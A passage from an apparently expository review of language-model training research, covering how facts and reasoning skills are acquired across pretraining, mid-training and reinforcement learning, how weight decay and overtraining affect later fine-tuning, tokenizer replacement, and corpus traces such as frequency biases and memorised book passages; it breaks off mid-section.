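Several groups have since tested the idea on less artificial material. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-2, trained from scratch on films and their directors and then fine-tuned on some of those films. The model answered more questions correctly about the remaining films when the pretraining text had phrased each fact in more ways. Accuracy also rose with the number of films in the fine-tuning set, so fine-tuning made some difference too.

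Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, found that rewording matters less than the biographies suggest. They took 36 documents that OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, could not have seen, including research papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and continued pretraining the model on them. In one condition, the model saw the original documents repeatedly. In others, they replaced some of the repetitions with paraphrases, or with a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers on the same material, keeping the number of tokens constant.

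In the run that stayed closest to OLMo 2's original training settings, the 7-billion-weight model started at 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents. Repeating the original documents raised the score to 37.2%, adding paraphrases raised it to 37.5%, and adding the explanatory texts as well raised it to 40.3%. The explanatory texts alone gave 42.3%, even though they contained the exact words of the answers less often than the originals did. Lee and colleagues report that paraphrases help only when batches are small, and offer this as a reason earlier studies disagreed. The advantage of explanatory texts was slight in a 1-billion-weight model and grew with model size.

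These gains are small compared with the jump from 9.7% to 96.6%, but the two experiments measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had memorised every fact completely, and variety determined whether they could use those facts to answer questions. OLMo 2 was trained on the new documents for only 100 steps and was still learning them. Its improvement also shows that ordinary next-token training can add usable facts to a model after pretraining.

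The explanation based on probes has also held up outside invented biographies. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied eleven released models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They chose relations the models had already learned, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned a model on some of the places without stating the rule, then tested whether it labeled other places correctly. A model that has learned "Paris, crab" can get "Munich, crab" right only by using the fact that both cities are in Europe.

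The models did this much better for some relations than for others. Within each model, success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how easily a simple probe could read the original relation from the model before fine-tuning. After controlling for how well the model could recall the relation, how many answers and training examples it had, and how often its subjects occurred in pretraining text, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. A model can therefore state a fact reliably and still be unable to build on it. The experiments with invented biographies show what makes a relation readable, which Mehri and Schütze could not test because they worked with finished models and could not vary the corpus.

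### Reasoning problems through three stages of training

Skills differ from facts in that a model may be able to solve problems harder than any in its training text. With released models, it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning created such an ability, because nobody knows which problems were in the corpus. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the data for all three training stages.

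They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams of quantities that depend on one another. For example, a zoo has 2 elephants and 4 more lions than elephants, and the question asks for the total number of animals. This takes two operations, 2 + 4 = 6 and 2 + 6 = 8. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and the same diagram can produce a story about animals in a zoo, teachers in a school or a film festival. A program checked every step of each solution, and a solution counted as correct only if all the steps and the final answer were right.

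Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. The base model's pass@128 was close to 100% on problems of that length, above zero on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and close to zero on problems with 15 to 20.

They then applied reinforcement learning with problems from one range of difficulty at a time. On problems of the length used in pretraining, pass@1 went up but pass@128 did not, whichever range they trained on. Pass@128 was already near its maximum on these problems, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable. On longer problems, pass@128 had room to rise. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised it both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the model had seen at any stage of training. The largest gain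 was 42%.

The results depended on the choice of training problems. Reward improved substantially during training on problems of 9 to 12 or 11 to 14 operations, but levelled off early on problems the model had already mastered and on those with 17 to 20 operations. The sampling barrier predicts the failure on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves, and to choose new ones as it improves.

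How much reinforcement learning could add also depended on the pretraining mix. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of pretraining problems with eight to ten operations, near the top of the original range, and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning. Pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose most, by over 22 points, when the problems with eight to ten operations made up 20% of the pretraining data. With larger shares, the base model started out better and reinforcement learning added less. Tests of what reinforcement learning can do may therefore have different results for different base models, even with the same method and problems.

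#### How much exposure a new setting needs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model can transfer a skill to a setting it has hardly seen. They pretrained models on zoo problems with up to 20 operations, plus a small share of school problems with only two operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every length. The models learned to solve long school problems, even those with 20 operations, when school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or none of it. The short problems seem to have taught the models how to express a calculation in terms of schools, which let them apply what they had learned about long calculations from the zoo problems.

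One per cent of the corpus was about 100 million tokens in this experiment, and would be 59 billion in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. Few subjects make up that much of a real corpus. Because the experiment used only one size of corpus, we can't tell whether the share or the absolute amount matters. The artificial corpus may also exaggerate the amount needed, since its vocabulary for schools appeared only in the school problems, while a web corpus mentions schools and teachers in many kinds of text.

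The type of example matters as well as the amount. When the 0.1% of school problems covered the full range from two to 20 operations, models transferred much of their skill to school problems after reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone. When pretraining had included 1% of the short school problems, there was little transfer if school problems made up 1% or less of the reinforcement learning data, but when they made up 10%, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points.

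So a model with no experience of a setting did not learn the skill there through reinforcement learning. Later training might still have closed the gap, but the researchers did not try the obvious remedy of showing worked school problems to such a model after pretraining.

#### Dividing computation between stages

The experiments on mid-training come closest to testing such a remedy. Zhang and colleagues started from the model pretrained on problems with two to ten operations and divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Both stages concentrated on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but mid-training supplied written solutions while reinforcement learning made the model find its own. Devoting 20% of the computation to reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on these problems. Devoting 80% gave better results on problems with more than 14 operations,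 where combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

With computation budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, however, reinforcement learning without mid-training gave the highest pass@128 on the longest problems. Mid-training appears to save the model a long search for its first successes, which matters less if a developer has enough computation for the search. In either case, next-token training after pretraining prepared the model for reinforcement learning in much the same way as pretraining would have.

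### Rare tasks and the size of the model

Larger models often learn tasks that smaller ones don't. A small network might be unable to represent the solution, or it might need more data. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that small networks also fail to learn some tasks because common tasks crowd out rare ones during training.

They begin with a formula that researchers have fitted to many training runs:

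loss = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. With unlimited data, the last term vanishes but the middle one remains. If α is 0.46, a model with a tenth as many weights has a middle term 2.9 times as large. If the formula holds, a large model with enough data will reach a lower loss than the small one can with any amount of data. Huang and colleagues concede that the formula may not hold in the limit, and we can't tell from it which tasks the small model fails to learn.

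To find out, they analysed a simple linear network that learns many tasks at once. Each task depends on several features of the input, some more important than others, and the network has room for only N features in total. They prove that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

utility = how often the task occurs × how important the feature is to it

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare task makes up 5%. The features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the top feature of the rare task has a utility of only 0.05. A network with room for four features will therefore use them all for the common task and learn nothing about the rare one. A network with room for five will also learn the rare task's top feature. If the rare task's share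 of the data doubles to 10%, the utility of its top feature rises to 0.10, and a network with room for four will learn that feature instead of the common task's fourth.

#### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

This explains what the best network of each size would contain, but training has to get there through many updates, and a rare task appears in few of them. When a batch does contain the rare task, the update moves the weights a little towards solving it, so even a small network learns something from the example.

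The next batches contain only common tasks. A small network doesn't have enough room for all their features, so it still makes sizeable errors on them. Those errors produce large updates to the same weights that the rare example changed, which undo most of what the network learned from it. By the time the rare task returns, the network has to learn it almost from scratch. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop.

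A large network has enough capacity to learn the common tasks almost completely. As its errors on those tasks shrink, they cause smaller updates, so what the network learns from one rare example survives until the next and accumulates.

The researchers tested this account by changing only the gap between examples of the rare task. They withheld the task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented all the missed examples in one batch, so that every network saw the same number overall. Longer gaps reduced what all the networks learned about the rare task, especially the narrow ones, which shows that the total number of examples was not all that mattered.

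#### The same test in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with two artificial tasks mixed in. For each task they picked 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary to stand for hidden values. Each example consisted of two of these tokens and an answer. One task was to decide which of the two values was larger, and the other was to add them in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing, so a model could do well on the test only if it had worked out the hidden values.

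The frequency of the examples varied from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and they solved the test pairs as well as the training pairs. In modular addition, only the larger models suddenly went from memorising pairs to solving new ones, and only when the task was frequent. Spacing also mattered, as models that saw 100 examples together every 100 batches did worse on the comparison task than models that saw one in each batch.

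The researchers also measured the direction in which each batch pushed the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They scored its similarity to the direction that would improve performance on the task, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated. In the model with 1 billion weights, ordinary text scored almost zero, so it had little effect on those neurons' work on the task. In the model with 20 million weights, it scored about 0.10 on average but varied widely between batches, overwhelming the effect of the examples. These measurements cover one task and neurons in one layer. They fit the proposed mechanism, but the experiments with gaps are stronger evidence because they changed the cause directly.

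#### Giving a small model more of the rare task

If competition between tasks is the problem, a developer may not need a larger model. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent in the training data could be a more efficient way to teach it. In their experiments, each model learned the artificial tasks better when they were more frequent, but for modular addition, high frequency did not make up for small size over the range they tested. A small model that uses more of its capacity for one task also has less for others, so this approach suits developers who need a few particular skills more than those who want a general model.

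The account also suggests that post-training can teach a small model something it missed in pretraining. In the linear experiments, every network was large enough to represent each task by itself, and failed to learn a task only because of the other tasks in the mix. Post-training can present the missing task with far less competition from other tasks. By the same reasoning, the skill might fade if training on ordinary text resumed, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not test models with more than 4 billion weights, and they accept that limits on what a network can represent and how fast it learns may also matter.

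### What size does and doesn't solve

Larger models did better in Huang and colleagues' experiments because they could retain what they had learned from rare examples. The models trained on single-wording biographies had already retained every fact, but a model more than five times the size still couldn't answer questions about those facts. A developer can therefore expect a larger model to learn rarer skills from the same corpus, but not necessarily to make better use of facts that are always worded the same way.

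Size may, however, change how much exposure a skill needs. A 1% share of school problems was enough for transfer in models with 100 million weights. Larger models would probably need a smaller share because they retain rare material better, but nobody has tested this with Zhang and colleagues' problems.

In all three studies, the corpus contained what the model needed or could easily have contained it, but there was too little of it or it was presented too uniformly. Depending on the study, question-and-answer fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or more of the same mixed text failed to make up for this. Next-token training worked when the data had varied descriptions, basic examples or a larger share of the task. Such data is easiest to add before pretraining, but the results with OLMo 2 and with mid-training show that adding some of it afterwards also works. For facts and skills like these,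 the type of data seems to matter more than whether the model is trained on it during or after pretraining.

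## Pretraining choices that make a model easier or harder to change

The same fine-tuning data can affect two models quite differently, even if both predicted text about equally well beforehand. Part of the difference comes from pretraining settings, which developers usually choose with only the pretraining loss in mind. These settings can affect how readily a model learns from further training (its plasticity) and how much it forgets while learning.

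### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In AdamW, a standard algorithm for training language models, the rule is

new weight = old weight − gradient step − learning rate × λ × old weight

where λ sets the strength of the decay and is usually 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0004, that removes 0.004% of a weight per update. A weight that the training text never pushed back up would halve in about 17,000 updates, or in about 1,700 if λ were 1.0.

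In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 designs, with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, using values of λ from 0 to 10. They trained most models on 20 tokens per weight, a ratio earlier researchers recommended for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks: six on written-out reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, five on language and common sense, and one on safety. The table gives the best values of λ for pretraining loss and for the reasoning tasks.

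| Model | Tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The match for the 4-billion-weight model means little, because Han and colleagues tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0 at that size.

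The OLMo 2 models trained on 140 tokens per weight give the clearest evidence that the lowest pretraining loss doesn't always lead to the best final model. Their loss was 2.609 with weight decay (λ) at 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, yet the two models with higher losses did better on reasoning after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the final score, which could reflect a head start rather than faster learning, but a head start is a less likely explanation here because these two models started with a worse loss. Strong decay did reduce average accuracy on five general tests before fine-tuning, from 61% with λ at 0.1 to 56% at 1.0. Across all the models, a lower pretraining loss still tended to go with better results later.

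The advantage of higher weight decay persisted when the researchers varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning, over 216 fine-tuned models. They offer three possible explanations:

- Probes could classify the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles more accurately from the activity of models with higher weight decay. Fine-tuning may therefore have had better-organised representations to build on. This fits Mehri and Schütze's finding that models generalise better from relations that a probe can easily read.
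- Higher decay simplified the matrices that determine which earlier positions each token draws on. With λ at 1.0, the number of independent directions these matrices used fell by about half, which may have kept the models from fitting incidental details of the pretraining text.
- The gap between the loss on training text and on held-out text shrank, so the models were less closely fitted to the particular text they had been trained on.

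The main experiments changed only λ, so they show that weight decay caused the improvement. These three changes occurred together, though, so the experiments don't show which one was responsible.

The best λ after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as training for the OLMo 2 models increased from 20 to 140 tokens per weight. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on more than 800 tokens per weight. Han and colleagues accept that for models trained this long, a lower pretraining loss may be worth more than extra plasticity. Their summary for the Kempner Institute at Harvard, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), lists much larger models and heavy use of reinforcement learning as open questions.

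### Pretraining for too long

More pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, an effect that Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call catastrophic overtraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, they took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, choosing the learning rate separately for each version. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It then performed about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

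The effect depended on the task and the size of the model. When OLMo-1B was trained to answer questions about images, its image score kept rising with more pretraining, although some of its text skills declined. OLMo-7B showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, express this with an approximation for small changes:

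rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature

The distance is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and the curvature is how sharply the loss bends upwards in that direction. If longer pretraining makes the curvature four times as large, fine-tuning that moves the weights the same distance does four times as much damage. The developer can offset this increase by halving the distance.

To test this, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. At first, extra pretraining still lowered the perplexity measured after adding noise, but eventually the growing sensitivity outweighed the benefits of training and that perplexity began to rise.

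They also prove that this happens in a simple linear network, which learns the strongest features of its data first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but adding noise to the weights then raises it by about c × s, where c depends on the amount of noise and the width of the network. If c is 0.2, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and the noise raises it by 0.10. For a feature of strength 0.1, the loss falls by only 0.01 and the noise raises it by 0.02. Once the network has learned the strong features, further pretraining therefore increases the loss it will have after its weights are disturbed.

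Fine-tuning changes a model's weights less randomly than adding noise does, and a developer can choose a lower learning rate to change them less. Springer and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their 30-million-weight models on six datasets, using the learning rate that worked best for each new task. With enough pretraining, perplexity on web text still got worse for four of the datasets, and performance on the new task got worse for two. Lower learning rates could reduce the damage, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

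### The amount of text or the learning rate

Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so later versions of OLMo-1B had trained at lower learning rates as well as on more text. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that this decay is an important cause of the growing sensitivity. High learning rates tend to push a model out of regions where the loss is sharply curved, while low ones let it settle there.

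Rofin and colleagues studied five models with published intermediate versions. Two of these, SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and a rapid decay at the end. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the decay began. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This supports Springer and colleagues' claim that later versions can forget more. However, Rofin and colleagues measured each version's drop from its own starting score, so a later version could drop further and still finish ahead of an earlier one if it started high enough.

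They acknowledge that the evidence about the cause is correlational. Springer and colleagues had already lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and sensitivity still grew with the amount of text. That doesn't fully separate the effect of more text from the effect of low learning rates, because a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more updates at low learning rates.

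Watts and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule directly. In models with 60 million weights, decaying the rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but a decay over the last 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best balance between learning a new task and retaining old ones. Higher peak learning rates also helped, even when they made the base model worse. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* recommends dropping the decay altogether.

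Another option is sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM. At each update, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, but it roughly doubles the computation per update. Watts and colleagues pretrained one 60-million-weight model with SAM and another without it, then fine-tuned both on code until they reached the same loss on it. The loss on web text rose by 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 without it.

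They then took a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and used SAM only during mid-training, which lasted 50 billion tokens. The resulting model scored 42.9 on a set of general tests, slightly below the 43.2 of a model with ordinary mid-training. After fine-tuning, it had forgotten 22% to 35% less on two mathematics datasets and one instruction dataset, but no less on a dataset about music. So pretraining does not fix a model's sensitivity, since a later stage with little more than 1% as many tokens reduced it substantially.

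Whoever fine-tunes a model can also limit forgetting by using a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights at different learning rates and found that, at the same training loss, those trained at lower rates had forgotten less. However, the comparison doesn't show how well the models did on new examples of the fine-tuning task, so developers can't use it to decide how low to set the rate.

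### Making a later skill last

Pretraining can also make a skill taught afterwards harder to remove. In *Learning to Remember*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, Feng (2026) trained models with 135 million and 1 billion weights in three stages, for example on web text, then text about music, then text about chemistry. The last stage represents a user fine-tuning a released model for another purpose.

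Mixing some of the music text into pretraining barely changed performance on music immediately after the second stage, as long as that stage ran until the model stopped improving. But after the chemistry stage, models that had seen more music text in pretraining had forgotten less about music. When Feng kept the total amount of music text constant, saving all of it for the second stage gave the best immediate performance, but putting some of it in pretraining gave better retention. Two models can therefore perform equally well at a skill when released but differ in how easily further training removes it. Feng tested music and instruction following, so it is unknown whether the same method would protect safety training.

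### Losing the ability to learn

Researchers had already seen lasting effects of early training in image networks. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained networks on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. If the switch came too late, the networks stayed less accurate even after long training on sharp pictures. The researchers compared this to critical periods in animals, when a lack of normal visual input can permanently impair sight.

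Loss of plasticity is more gradual: a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues (2024) found it in networks trained on long sequences of changing image tasks, and smaller networks lost plasticity sooner. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode tokens.

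They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they made a copy of the model, trained it on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its loss fell. They discarded the copy afterward, so Vietnamese was always new to the model. At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. This slowdown started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The slowdown was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it.

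Their fitted formula for when the decline begins is

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by about 77%. For a billion weights the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, close to where Springer and colleagues found overtraining in OLMo-1B, and for 7 billion weights it gives about 9 trillion. But the latter model is 22 times as large as any that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained, and the agreement with OLMo-1B may be a coincidence, because the two groups measured different things.

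Three of the smaller models also declined when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so switching between languages was not the whole cause. Learning-rate decay was not the cause either, because the researchers kept the rate constant after a short warm-up. They also checked for signs of damage inside the models. In one model, over 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive, but neither inactive units nor the size of the weights consistently tracked the decline.

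Rofin and colleagues, by contrast, describe overtrained models as more plastic, meaning they pick up new features and lose old ones more easily. The two descriptions are compatible, because a model can change a lot with each update and still take longer to reach a good result on a new task.

None of this establishes a critical period for language models. To test for one, researchers would have to withhold some kind of text early in pretraining, supply it later, and compare the result with a model that had it throughout. OLMo 2 learned new facts late in training, and Olmo 3 improved substantially in mathematics from mid-training. These results show that late data can work, but not that it works as well as early data would have.

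### Replacing the tokenizer

Ordinary post-training doesn't change the tokenizer, but a developer can replace it. A model has a table with a row of numbers for each token it can read, and usually a second table for scoring each token it might write next. In the OLMo 2 model that Han and colleagues used, each table has 100,278 rows of 2,048 numbers. Together the tables hold about 411 million weights, more than a quarter of the model's total. A new tokenizer needs new tables, but the developer can keep the other layers.

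Suppose the old tokenizer splits "photosynthesis" into "photo", "synth" and "esis", and the new one keeps it whole. Developers commonly copy the embedding rows for tokens that both tokenizers share, and start each new token's row as the average of the rows for its old pieces. They then resume next-token training, sometimes adjusting only the embedding tables at first.

Setting a new token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the tokens it replaces is crude because the average ignores their order. The model's early layers had also learned to combine three tokens into one word, and now receive the word as a single token. The model's predictions therefore get worse immediately after the change and need further training to recover. Common tokens appear often enough to recover quickly, while rare ones need much more text. This training can also cause forgetting, especially if the new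 text covers only one language or subject. To measure the damage, a developer should compare bits per byte, not loss per token.

Developers can pretrain a model so that its table of input tokens is easier to replace later. Chen and colleagues (2023) repeatedly reset this table while pretraining a model, so that the other layers learned to work with unfamiliar tables. The model then adapted faster to new languages when it received a new table.

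## Traces of the training corpus in released models

Most people who study a language model have only the finished model, and for many commercial models they can't see the weights or the training data. They can still question the model, and its answers often reveal something about the text it learned from. Such tests also work on models far larger than researchers can afford to train from scratch on known data.

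A trace found in this way has survived the developer's training, but an outsider can't tell whether the developer tried to remove it. Observing the trace therefore shows at most that a property is fixed in practice under one developer's methods.

### Predictions that follow word counts

A language model learns early which words are common, and this affects its predictions throughout pretraining. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how much of a model's behaviour such simple regularities account for. They examined 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. For each checkpoint they recorded the log-probability of more than 110,000 words in ordinary sentences, none of which occurred in the training text. They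 then tried to predict these numbers from three heuristics:

- Frequency is how often the word occurs in the corpus. "The" scores high in any sentence and "photosynthesis" scores low.
- The n-gram probability is how often the word follows the few words before it. For "there" after "once upon a time", it is the share of occurrences of those four words that continue with "there". If the whole five-word sequence never occurs, the method falls back on a shorter one.
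- Similarity is how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. After "the surgeon walked into the", "hospital" scores higher than "stadium".

The prediction is a weighted sum:

ln p(word) ≈ a + b1 × ln(frequency) + b2 × ln(5-gram probability) + b3 × similarity

where a and the three weights are fitted separately for each checkpoint. At its best, the sum explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probability between words, depending on the model.

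That peak came very early in pretraining, when the models had learned little beyond which words are common. As training went on, the weight on frequency fell, the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and the fit worsened. Even so, after the first steps the three heuristics never explained less than half of the variation. The fit fell most in the largest models, which by then did better on standard tests than the smaller ones. Their predictions presumably drew on more complex patterns, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models learn rarer tasks.

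A good fit does not by itself show a flaw, because common words are also common in new text, and even a perfect predictor of English would follow these heuristics to some extent. Michaelov and colleagues find that the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts alone would suggest. But most five-word sequences are rare, so their counts are unreliable, and a good predictor would also use word frequency to compensate.

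The fit hardly changed when the word counts came from a corpus that the model had not been trained on, so the traces were not specific to one corpus either. Three architectures trained on the same text in the same order also made very similar predictions. The likely cause is therefore next-token prediction on English text in general. All of the models were pretraining checkpoints, so the results don't show how much of the pattern remains after post-training.

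Even in a base model, the size of a frequency effect can depend on the prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested how well five Pythia models copy tokens. Each model received four tokens followed by the first two again, and had to produce the third. The models copied rare tokens less accurately than common ones, but adding two solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gap in the three largest. The best of these then scored at least 96% at every frequency level, so the gap may have narrowed partly because accuracy was close to its maximum. Still, the examples improved accuracy on rare tokens without changing the weights.

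### The same cipher with likely and unlikely answers

Post-trained models show a similar preference for probable text, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Each message has one correct answer, which can be found by decoding each letter separately. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

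Bayes' rule offers an explanation. Suppose a model has to choose between the correct answer A and a wrong answer B. Then

odds of A over B = [P(cipher | A) / P(cipher | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The first ratio measures how much better A fits the coded message than B does, and the second measures how much more likely A is than B as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, B doesn't fit the message at all, so the second ratio has no effect. For an imperfect one, A might fit only 100 times better. If A and B are equally likely as text, the model should still choose A 99% of the time. If B is 1,000 times as likely as A, the odds of choosing A fall to 1 to 10, and the model should choose it only about 9% of the time.

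McCoy and colleagues also compared common tasks with rare ones of about the same difficulty. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times as common in internet text as one that shifts by 12, because people use the 13-place shift to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but decoded the same sentence from the 12-place cipher as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." In another example, it correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

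The researchers attribute these effects to next-word prediction, which takes up most of a model's training, and leave the role of instruction tuning for later work. They had no version of GPT-4 from before post-training to compare, so the tests can't show whether post-training weakened or strengthened the effects, or by how much. Supervised fine-tuning might have strengthened them, because its examples are usually fluent sentences.

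#### Reasoning models

A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems to write out its reasoning before answering. Although this training rewards correct answers instead of likely text, the model's accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

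Whether the effect shrank from GPT-4 to o1-preview depends on how one measures it. GPT-4 was about four times as accurate on likely answers as on unlikely ones, and o1-preview about twice as accurate. But the gap in accuracy grew from 38 to 45 percentage points. GPT-4 failed 1.8 times as often on unlikely answers as on likely ones, while o1-preview failed 6.6 times as often. The new model was much better at both kinds of message, but it was still clearly more accurate when the answer was likely.

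The advantage of common tasks over rare ones was much smaller in o1-preview. For example, the model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy, and from the second letters with 99.9%. Scores that high leave almost no room for a difference to show, so the researchers made two of the tests harder. When every word in a list began with i, the model sorted the words much more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the encoded messages were unlikely text, it decoded ciphers that shift letters by 13 better than those that shift them by 12. It also wrote longer reasoning for the rare kinds of cipher and acronym, even where its accuracy was about the same as on the common kinds.

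The preference may persist partly because the model generates its written reasoning token by token, so probable text has an advantage at every step. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that don't depend on probability, such as a tool that runs code. A short program decodes any shift cipher perfectly, so a developer could solve the practical problem without changing the preference in the weights.

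#### Related tests from 2026

The closest tests from 2026 don't repeat the cipher experiment on that year's leading models, so it is unclear how large the gap is in those models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) used shift ciphers to test a method that writes task instructions automatically, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025. The new instructions raised accuracy most for uncommon shifts, possibly because they told the models how to wrap around the alphabet when a shift runs past the last letter. With a shift of 10, however, Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably while GPT-4o got worse. These results suggest that part of the weakness on rare ciphers came from missing instructions, which a user can supply without training the model further.

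*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested whether models follow a supplied table after someone changes its contents. The questions keep the same wording and require the same steps, but the correct answers change. On questions that only required reading one cell, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well with the original and altered tables, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.64 percentage points lower with the altered ones. The gap was much larger when a question required combining tables or reasoning over several steps. It was smaller in stronger models but did not disappear.

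This test concerns remembered facts more than probable wording. The models may have done worse on the altered tables because remembered facts interfered with reading them, or better on the original tables because remembered facts helped them answer without reading properly. In the second case, the models would be no worse at using unfamiliar data than their general skill at reading tables would suggest.

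### Passages stored word for word

The most specific trace of a corpus is a passage that a model can reproduce exactly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for such passages from 200 books in 14 models with public weights. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that some developers are known to have used for training.

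The researchers took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens:

p = p1 × p2 × … × p50

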